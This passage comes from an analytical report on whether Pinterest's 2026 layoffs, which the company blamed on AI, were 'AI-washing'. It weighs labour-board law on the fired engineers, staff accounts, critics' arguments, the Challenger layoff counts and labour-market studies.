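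Other technology companies have faced similar disputes. Google said in 2019 that it had fired two employees, Laurence Berland and Kathryn Spiers, for breaking its data-security policies. A year later, the NLRB filed a complaint alleging that the firings were illegal (Abril, 2020, *Google illegally fired two activist employees, federal labor board alleges*). A complaint only opens the case, but it shows that citing a data policy doesn't necessarily protect an employer. In July 2026, an NLRB judge found that Atlassian had broken the law by firing an outspoken engineer after a clash with its leaders on Slack, and ordered the company to reinstate the engineer, according to Human Resources Director's *Atlassian ordered to reinstate engineer sacked over Slack clash with leadership* (2026).

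The protection has limits. Law360's *NLRB Atty. OKs Microsoft's Gaza Protest Firings* reported an NLRB attorney's opinion that Microsoft could lawfully fire two workers who had organised a protest about the war in Gaza, because the protest was not clearly enough connected to their work. Martin would not have had that problem, since layoffs plainly concern working conditions. But he might have faced a less sympathetic Board, and Sachs thought it conceivable that the NLRB would rule against the engineers under the Trump administration. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reported that the Board's Republican majority has since dropped tests that gave workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity. Nobody has accused Martin of an outburst, so that change shows the Board's general direction more than his likely result.

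Farrar said Martin was "considering all his legal options" in April. Workers normally have six months to file a charge with the NLRB, which would have given the two engineers until about the end of July. By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a charge or lawsuit from either engineer, or of a ruling on the firings. They could have settled privately or decided a case wasn't worth the trouble. In November, Law360 reported a lawsuit against Pinterest's leaders, but a shareholder brought it and it concerned other matters.

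Even a ruling in Martin's favour would have established only that Pinterest punished him unlawfully, not whether it told the truth about why it cut the other jobs.

### Whether staff believed the AI explanation

The most detailed testimony about AI comes from Bonnie Kate Wolf, a designer who was laid off and wrote about it on LinkedIn. According to Information Age, Wolf said she had told her manager in 2025 that she was worried about layoffs caused by AI, and "was told not to worry". She wrote that employees heard at a staff gathering that "in the future" they would all be "managers of AIs". She took this to mean she would supervise some kind of AI employees instead of designing things herself.

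Wolf's account adds design to the few functions known to have lost people. It also hints that Pinterest cut designers in anticipation, since managers who expected AI to do much of the design work may have thought they would soon need fewer of them. But the remark she reports was about how jobs would change, not how many would remain, and she doesn't say that any software had taken over her work by January.

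Wolf also said she had worked on some AI projects at Pinterest, so the company dismissed someone with relevant experience while it was moving resources into AI. Pinterest may have wanted different skills, such as building models, or may have cut her team for reasons unrelated to her projects.

She quoted an email in which Ready told staff that the company was "doubling down on an AI-forward approach" and prioritizing AI-focused roles, teams and "ways of working". Staff therefore heard much the same AI explanation as the public. The phrase "ways of working" suggests that Ready expected the remaining employees to use AI more in their own jobs, and anyone who had been told to prepare to manage AIs could easily have connected the layoffs with that instruction.

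Martin was more sceptical. According to Feiner, he felt that Pinterest had been unclear about its reasons for the layoffs and had sometimes contradicted itself. Contradictions would be useful evidence, but Feiner's article gives no examples. The current employee she interviewed criticised the company's communication and the firing without disputing the AI strategy. Neither Wolf nor Martin is reported to have called the AI explanation false.

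Both also had reason to resent the company, which affects what they chose to emphasise but doesn't make them wrong. They are good witnesses to what managers told them and how it felt to work there. Neither claims to have attended the discussions in which executives and directors decided on the cut, so they can't show the board's motive.

The evidence that the firings damaged trust is stronger. The current employee told The Verge that Martin's dismissal "sent chills down my back" and that many colleagues felt the same, and took the message to be "Stay in line, don't speak out or you'll be terminated." The employee spoke only on condition of anonymity, and others may have kept quiet out of similar fear, or because they accepted the AI explanation and saw no need to speak to a reporter. The small number of public critics therefore doesn't show what the rest of the staff believed.

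## The case that this was AI-washing, and the replies

People outside Pinterest suggested, mostly in articles about layoffs in general, that the company was using AI as a pretext. Few of them had looked closely at Pinterest.

### Who named Pinterest

Engadget ended its report on the job cuts by noting that some people doubted such explanations and that "some entities could be engaging in something called AI-washing". It did not say that Pinterest was one of them. On 28 January, *Pinterest to Lay Off Nearly 15% of Staff in AI Shift* (Jungco, 2026) repeated a similar doubt that CNBC had attributed to unnamed experts. Neither article compared Pinterest's explanation with its sales or accounts.

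The New York Times article that Oman Observer reprinted on 1 February listed Pinterest, Amazon and HP as companies that had linked job cuts to AI, then reported that sceptics thought some corporations were being disingenuous. The experts it quoted, Peter Cappelli and Molly Kinder, described a type of layoff and did not mention Pinterest. A summary published the next day, *50,000 Workers Were Told AI Took Their Jobs. Was It Really ‘AI-Washing’?* (Small, 2026), named Pinterest and Amazon in its first paragraph and began its second with "But experts say many companies are 'AI-washing'". Many readers would have concluded that experts had accused Pinterest.

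*AI-washing* (2026), published by the little-known website The Biggish, made a more direct accusation. It named Pinterest, Amazon and the chemical manufacturer Dow, and said most such firms lacked AI mature enough to replace the people they were cutting. It also said all three had cited AI as the reason for the cuts, though Amazon had denied that AI was behind its layoffs.

The Daily Herald's *Some companies tie AI to layoffs, but the reality is more complicated* called Pinterest "the most explicit" of the companies that had blamed AI. The article relied mainly on the spokesperson's statement, which made a stronger claim than the filing. Dow arguably went further by tying 4,500 layoffs to a plan for "utilizing AI and automation" to raise productivity, which comes closer to saying that machines will do the work.

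The critics who examined Pinterest's position were stock market and advertising analysts, such as Jeremy Goldman of eMarketer and the team at RBC. They doubted that the AI strategy would succeed, or saw the layoffs as a sign of weak revenue, but they did not accuse the company of giving a false reason. The charge of AI-washing therefore rests on general arguments, some of which fit Pinterest much better than others.

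### The comparison with Amazon

Amazon announced 16,000 corporate job cuts on 28 January, the day after Pinterest's plan became public. It had already cut 14,000 in October. Journalists wrote about the two companies' layoffs together. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had predicted in June 2025 that AI would shrink its corporate workforce over the next few years.

But Amazon did not blame AI for the January cuts. It did not mention AI in its memo to employees, according to CBS News' *More companies are pointing to AI as they lay off employees*, and told the press that AI was "not the reason behind the vast majority of these reductions". It said it wanted fewer layers of management and less bureaucracy. If Amazon was really freeing up money for AI investment, as most analysts thought, it played down AI's role, which is nearly the opposite of AI-washing.

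Pinterest emphasised AI in January and mentioned layers of management only in February, when Donnelly explained the plan to investors. Pinterest and Amazon may both have been thinning out management and spending more on computing, but describing it differently. Amazon's denial is therefore no evidence that Pinterest's explanation was false.

N. Lee Plumb, whom Amazon laid off in January, gave the clearest account of how AI-washing might work. He told reporters that a company with too many staff could cut some of them and attribute the cuts to AI, and "now you've got a value story". His theory fits Pinterest better than Amazon, which had just declined to attribute its layoffs to AI. Plumb was running for Congress on a platform critical of the technology industry's hiring, so he had a reason to want attention.

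His own case and others like it make it harder to believe that companies that say they are reorganising around AI chose whom to dismiss by their AI skills. He was his team's head of "AI enablement", and he says Amazon had flagged him as one of the heaviest users of its AI coding tool. Expedia, the travel website, gave an explanation similar to Pinterest's and cut 162 technology workers in Seattle, including machine-learning scientists. Bonnie Kate Wolf, the designer Pinterest laid off, had worked on some of its AI projects too. However, a firm may need one kind of AI specialist and not another.

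### A better story for investors

Critics argue that executives blame layoffs on AI because it sounds better than blaming weak sales. Kinder said a company that attributes layoffs to AI is telling the market, "I'm cutting-edge, I've adopted AI, and I've figured out savings." Forrester analyst J.P. Gownder said in The Daily Upside's *With AI Washing, C-Suite Lets Tech Take the Credit and the Blame* that chief executives love AI-washing because it makes them sound innovative. Even Andy Challenger, whose firm, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, counts the layoffs that employers attribute to AI, said in its January report that "the market appears to be rewarding companies that mention it."

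Pinterest had a motive to attribute the layoffs to AI because its advertising sales were weak. A company with booming sales would have less to gain from such a flattering explanation.

However, nearly every struggling company has the same motive, so the motive alone can't show which of them acted on it. Many gave unflattering reasons for their layoffs. In January 2026, US employers blamed lost contracts for 30,784 job cuts and market and economic conditions for 28,392, but AI for only 7,624. Home Depot said neither AI nor automation was behind its 800 cuts, and Peloton said its layoffs were part of a drive to reduce costs.

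Small's article also suggested that companies may blame AI to avoid criticism over subjects such as tariffs. Employers did seem reluctant to mention tariffs, which they blamed for just 294 job cuts in January. At Pinterest, however, Ready and Donnelly told investors in November and again in February that tariffs were hurting the company's largest advertisers.

The timing also counts against the argument that Pinterest used the AI explanation to hide weak sales from shareholders. Pinterest included the sales changes in its January filing, and only 16 days later Ready told investors that he was not satisfied with the company's revenue. Pinterest might still have wanted a good headline on the first day, when most people heard about the layoffs.

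### Cutting jobs before the AI is ready

Forrester and Cappelli both objected that companies were dismissing people before having AI that could do the work. Karan Girotra, a professor of management at Cornell University, explained in the Daily Herald why even good tools might not make anyone redundant at first. Most of the gain goes to individual employees, who finish their work earlier. An employer can manage with fewer people only after slowly reorganising teams and management around the time saved.

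These remarks date from January and early February 2026, so they describe the right period for judging Pinterest, which decided on its cuts in January. They are a poor guide to what AI could do by the autumn, because AI systems improved greatly during the rest of the year, especially at writing software. Pinterest's managers may, however, have foreseen this improvement when they decided on the cuts.

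The objection is strong against a company that says AI has taken over its employees' work. Block came close to saying so when it cut nearly half its staff, and LeadDev reported that at least four employees said the company had rehired them within weeks. That is a tiny fraction of the 4,000 it cut, but Forrester has predicted that companies will "quietly" reverse more than half of the layoffs they attribute to AI once they find they still need the people.

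Pinterest said in January that it planned to reinvest, and its filing never claimed that AI could do the work of the people it dismissed, so its later hiring of new sales staff is weak evidence of AI-washing. The hiring would matter more if managers had privately expected AI to replace the designers or sales staff they dismissed, but no public document shows that they did.

### Overhiring

Ben May of Oxford Economics suspected that some companies were pointing to "technological change instead of past overhiring", according to CBS News. Technology companies hired rapidly during the pandemic, when people spent more time and money online, and many later found that they had too many staff. The Times article reported that technology companies had cut more than 700,000 jobs worldwide since 2022, according to the tracking site Layoffs.fyi, and that much of this was a correction for overhiring. Girotra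 thought Amazon was still making that correction in January 2026.

The pandemic overhiring explanation fits Pinterest less well. The company cut staff twice in the winter of 2022–23, when it had roughly 4,000 employees, and most of its later growth came after the pandemic boom had ended. If it had too many people in January 2026, it had probably hired many of them in the previous two or three years, under the same chief executive who approved the layoffs. That would be more embarrassing than a mistake from 2021, when nobody knew how long the boom would last.

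The figures for 2025 also don't show obvious overhiring. Pinterest's headcount rose by about 11% over the year, from 4,666 to roughly 5,200, while revenue rose by 16%. Company-wide figures can hide surplus staff in particular departments, though, and Donnelly's remark about reducing layers implies that management thought it had too many managers. So overhiring may have contributed to the layoffs, but the usual explanation, that companies hired too many people during the pandemic, doesn't account for them.

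### Moving money from staff to AI

Another reply to the critics is that AI can cause layoffs without doing any of the laid-off employees' work, because a company may cut jobs to buy chips. Andy Challenger made this point in May, in his firm's report on April's job cuts, when technology companies were announcing large layoffs and often citing their spending on AI. Whether or not individual jobs were being replaced by AI, he said, "the money for those roles is" (Challenger, Gray & Christmas).

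On this view, Pinterest's explanation could be entirely honest. The company said it aimed to move resources, and its spending on chips did rise. Other companies were under similar pressure, because developing AI takes expensive chips, data centres and specialists.

Lisa Simon, chief economist at the labour-data company Revelio Labs, was more doubtful about companies in general. She told CBS News that they want to get rid of departments that "no longer serve them", and that for now AI is "a little bit of a front and an excuse". If that is true of a company, it would have closed the department anyway, and AI is just a respectable way to spend the money it saved. Simon thought AI was affecting hiring more than layoffs, because companies were realising they could do more with the staff they had.

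Challenger and Simon could look at the same budget, with payroll down and AI spending up, and disagree about whether AI caused the layoffs, and Pinterest's published accounts can't settle the question.

The dispute is also partly about what "AI-washing" means. In Forrester's broader sense, a company that lays off salespeople to pay for AI it hasn't built yet could be AI-washing even if it told the truth about where the money was going. Critics who use the term this way aren't necessarily accusing Pinterest of lying.

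Pinterest has not answered the charge in detail. Its closest reply appears in Lazzaro's March article, which mentioned critics who say companies use AI as "a convenient excuse" and then quoted a Pinterest spokesperson. The spokesperson repeated the company's January explanation and said it wanted to handle the changes "with empathy and responsibility". The statement neither denies that weak sales contributed nor gives any figures. However, the article doesn't show what question the spokesperson was answering, so the lack of a denial is only weak evidence.

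The same article gives Pinterest some indirect support. Vicky Gkiza, the product executive, said, "We're a smaller company, so cost matters", and added that relying fully on other companies' AI models would be very expensive. She was explaining Pinterest's move to open models, not the job cuts. But her comment shows that managers were worried about the cost of AI around the time of the layoffs, which makes it more believable that they looked for savings elsewhere to pay for it.

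### Whether outsiders can check the explanation

Some critics worry more that outsiders can't tell whether a company's explanation is true than that the company is lying. "We just don't know," Girotra said when asked about AI and layoffs. He thought the people making these decisions "just need to cut costs and make it happen" and did not much care what reason the company gave. If so, even an honest manager might struggle to say whether AI was the cause.

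Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data company Lightcast, said employers could make their plans easier to check by naming the problem AI is meant to solve, choosing measures of success and comparing the results with how they worked before. Human Resources Director, which reported her advice in an October article, added that without a plan naming the work to be redesigned or the skills to be built, AI looks "a lot like plain cost cutting".

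Pinterest's January filing fails this test because the company named no task and no measure of success. But Magrini was talking about using AI to change how people work. A plan to move money needs a budget that shows how much the company saved and what it bought. Donnelly provided part of one in February, which is more than many companies offer, but she left out the split between AI talent and sales, the figure most relevant to the charge.

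The lack of proof weakens the accusation as well as the explanation. A critic who says the AI explanation can't be checked can't also be confident that it is false. But only Pinterest could settle the matter, because it has the budgets and board papers. It is therefore fair to hold its silence on the missing figures against it to some extent and to treat its explanation as unproven, but that falls well short of showing that the company was dishonest.

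### The count of layoffs blamed on AI

Almost every article on AI-washing cites Challenger, Gray & Christmas's count of 54,836 job cuts that US employers attributed to AI in 2025. By the end of November, the firm's 2026 count had reached 142,393, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). That was 160% more than in the same months of 2025, even though employers had announced 41% fewer job cuts in total. AI's share of all announced cuts rose from about 5% to 21%.

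Part of that rise came from a drop in government job cuts, which were exceptionally high in 2025 and then fell by 92%, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas. That drop made the 2026 total much smaller. Without government cuts, AI's share would still have risen sharply, from roughly 6% to 21%.

The firm takes employers' reasons as given and counts planned cuts, some of which may never happen. Its monthly figures also rise and fall sharply, while the technology changes more steadily.

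| Month in 2026 | Job cuts blamed on AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,624 | 7% |
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |

A few large employers probably account for most of the change in the monthly AI totals between May and November, since AI did not get much worse at office work and then recover in that time. In November, for example, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and gave AI as one of the reasons. Employers in Ohio, where it has its headquarters, announced 15,790 cuts that month, compared with 1,380 a year earlier. If most of those cuts were Procter & Gamble's and Challenger's firm attributed them to AI, one company accounted for well over half of the month's AI total, and its cuts may take four years to complete.

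January's figure of 7,624 layoffs attributed to AI depends heavily on employers' choice of words. CBS News' *Layoffs jumped in January as companies pull back on hiring* (2026) named Pinterest and Dow as companies that had partly attributed layoffs to AI. If the figure included both companies' cuts in full, they would make up as much as 69% of it. It can't have included all of Amazon's 16,000 cuts, which are more than twice the total. If Amazon had attributed those cuts to AI, the figure could have tripled without any change in Amazon's use of AI.

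The count therefore can't support either side of the argument about Pinterest. If it includes Pinterest, it does so because of the company's own statement in January, which critics dispute. The count does show that AI was a common explanation among Pinterest's peers. Technology companies accounted for about 51,000 of the 2025 cuts that employers attributed to AI. They may have copied one another's language, or been the first to use AI seriously and spend heavily on it.

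### What surveys and labour-market studies add

Surveys of executives provide evidence of AI's effects that doesn't depend on the wording of layoff announcements. In August, Tangermann (2026) reported in *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* that more than 90% of executives in one survey had seen no effect of AI on employment, and almost as many had seen none on productivity. Executives have little reason to understate AI's benefits, so this is fairly good evidence that AI had not replaced workers at most companies.

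The survey is much weaker evidence about Pinterest, which is a technology company with its own AI engineers and could easily belong to the remaining 10%. The answers may also depend on how executives understood the question. An executive who had cut jobs to pay for AI chips might say that AI had affected employment, or that it had not, because no software had replaced anyone.

The survey is compatible with Challenger's count because it measures companies rather than jobs. If a few very large employers made most of the AI cuts, more than 90% of executives could truthfully report no effect while AI accounted for a fifth of announced layoffs. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the November figures, offers some support for this. It said in December that studies had found no mass unemployment from AI so far, but relatively more layoffs at large companies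 that had adopted it, and a greater effect on people early in their careers.

Other surveys cover AI-washing directly. The Biggish reported in its headline that 59% of firms admitted presenting cuts as AI-driven for appearances. If that figure is accurate, the charge against any one company would be more plausible from the outset. But the site's error about Amazon is a reason for caution, and anonymous admissions by other managers can't show what Pinterest's managers did.

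Labour-market studies measure jobs and pay rather than relying on what companies say. According to Axios, the investment company Vanguard found that employment and wages had both grown faster over the previous two years in the occupations whose tasks AI could affect most than in less exposed occupations. A study by the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre that Kinder worked with, found that AI had not yet meaningfully changed the overall job market. *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) presented the Yale study's findings as a reason to suspect AI-washing.

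Both studies appeared by early February 2026, so they can't cover the improvements in AI later that year. More recent evidence supports the same conclusion but is less detailed. Magrini said in October that people were claiming AI was replacing workers en masse, and that "we are not seeing that in the labor data". Her statement doesn't rule out smaller effects in particular occupations or companies.

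A cut the size of Pinterest's is too small to show up in national data. Even 780 jobs would be less than half of one percent of the 178,450 that technology companies said they would cut in the first eleven months of 2026. The number of design jobs could grow nationally while one company dismisses its designers. The studies also look mainly for signs that AI is doing people's work. If Pinterest dismissed a salesperson to spend the salary on chips, and the salesperson soon found a similar job elsewhere, total employment in sales would not change, even though Pinterest had told the truth about the reason for the dismissal.
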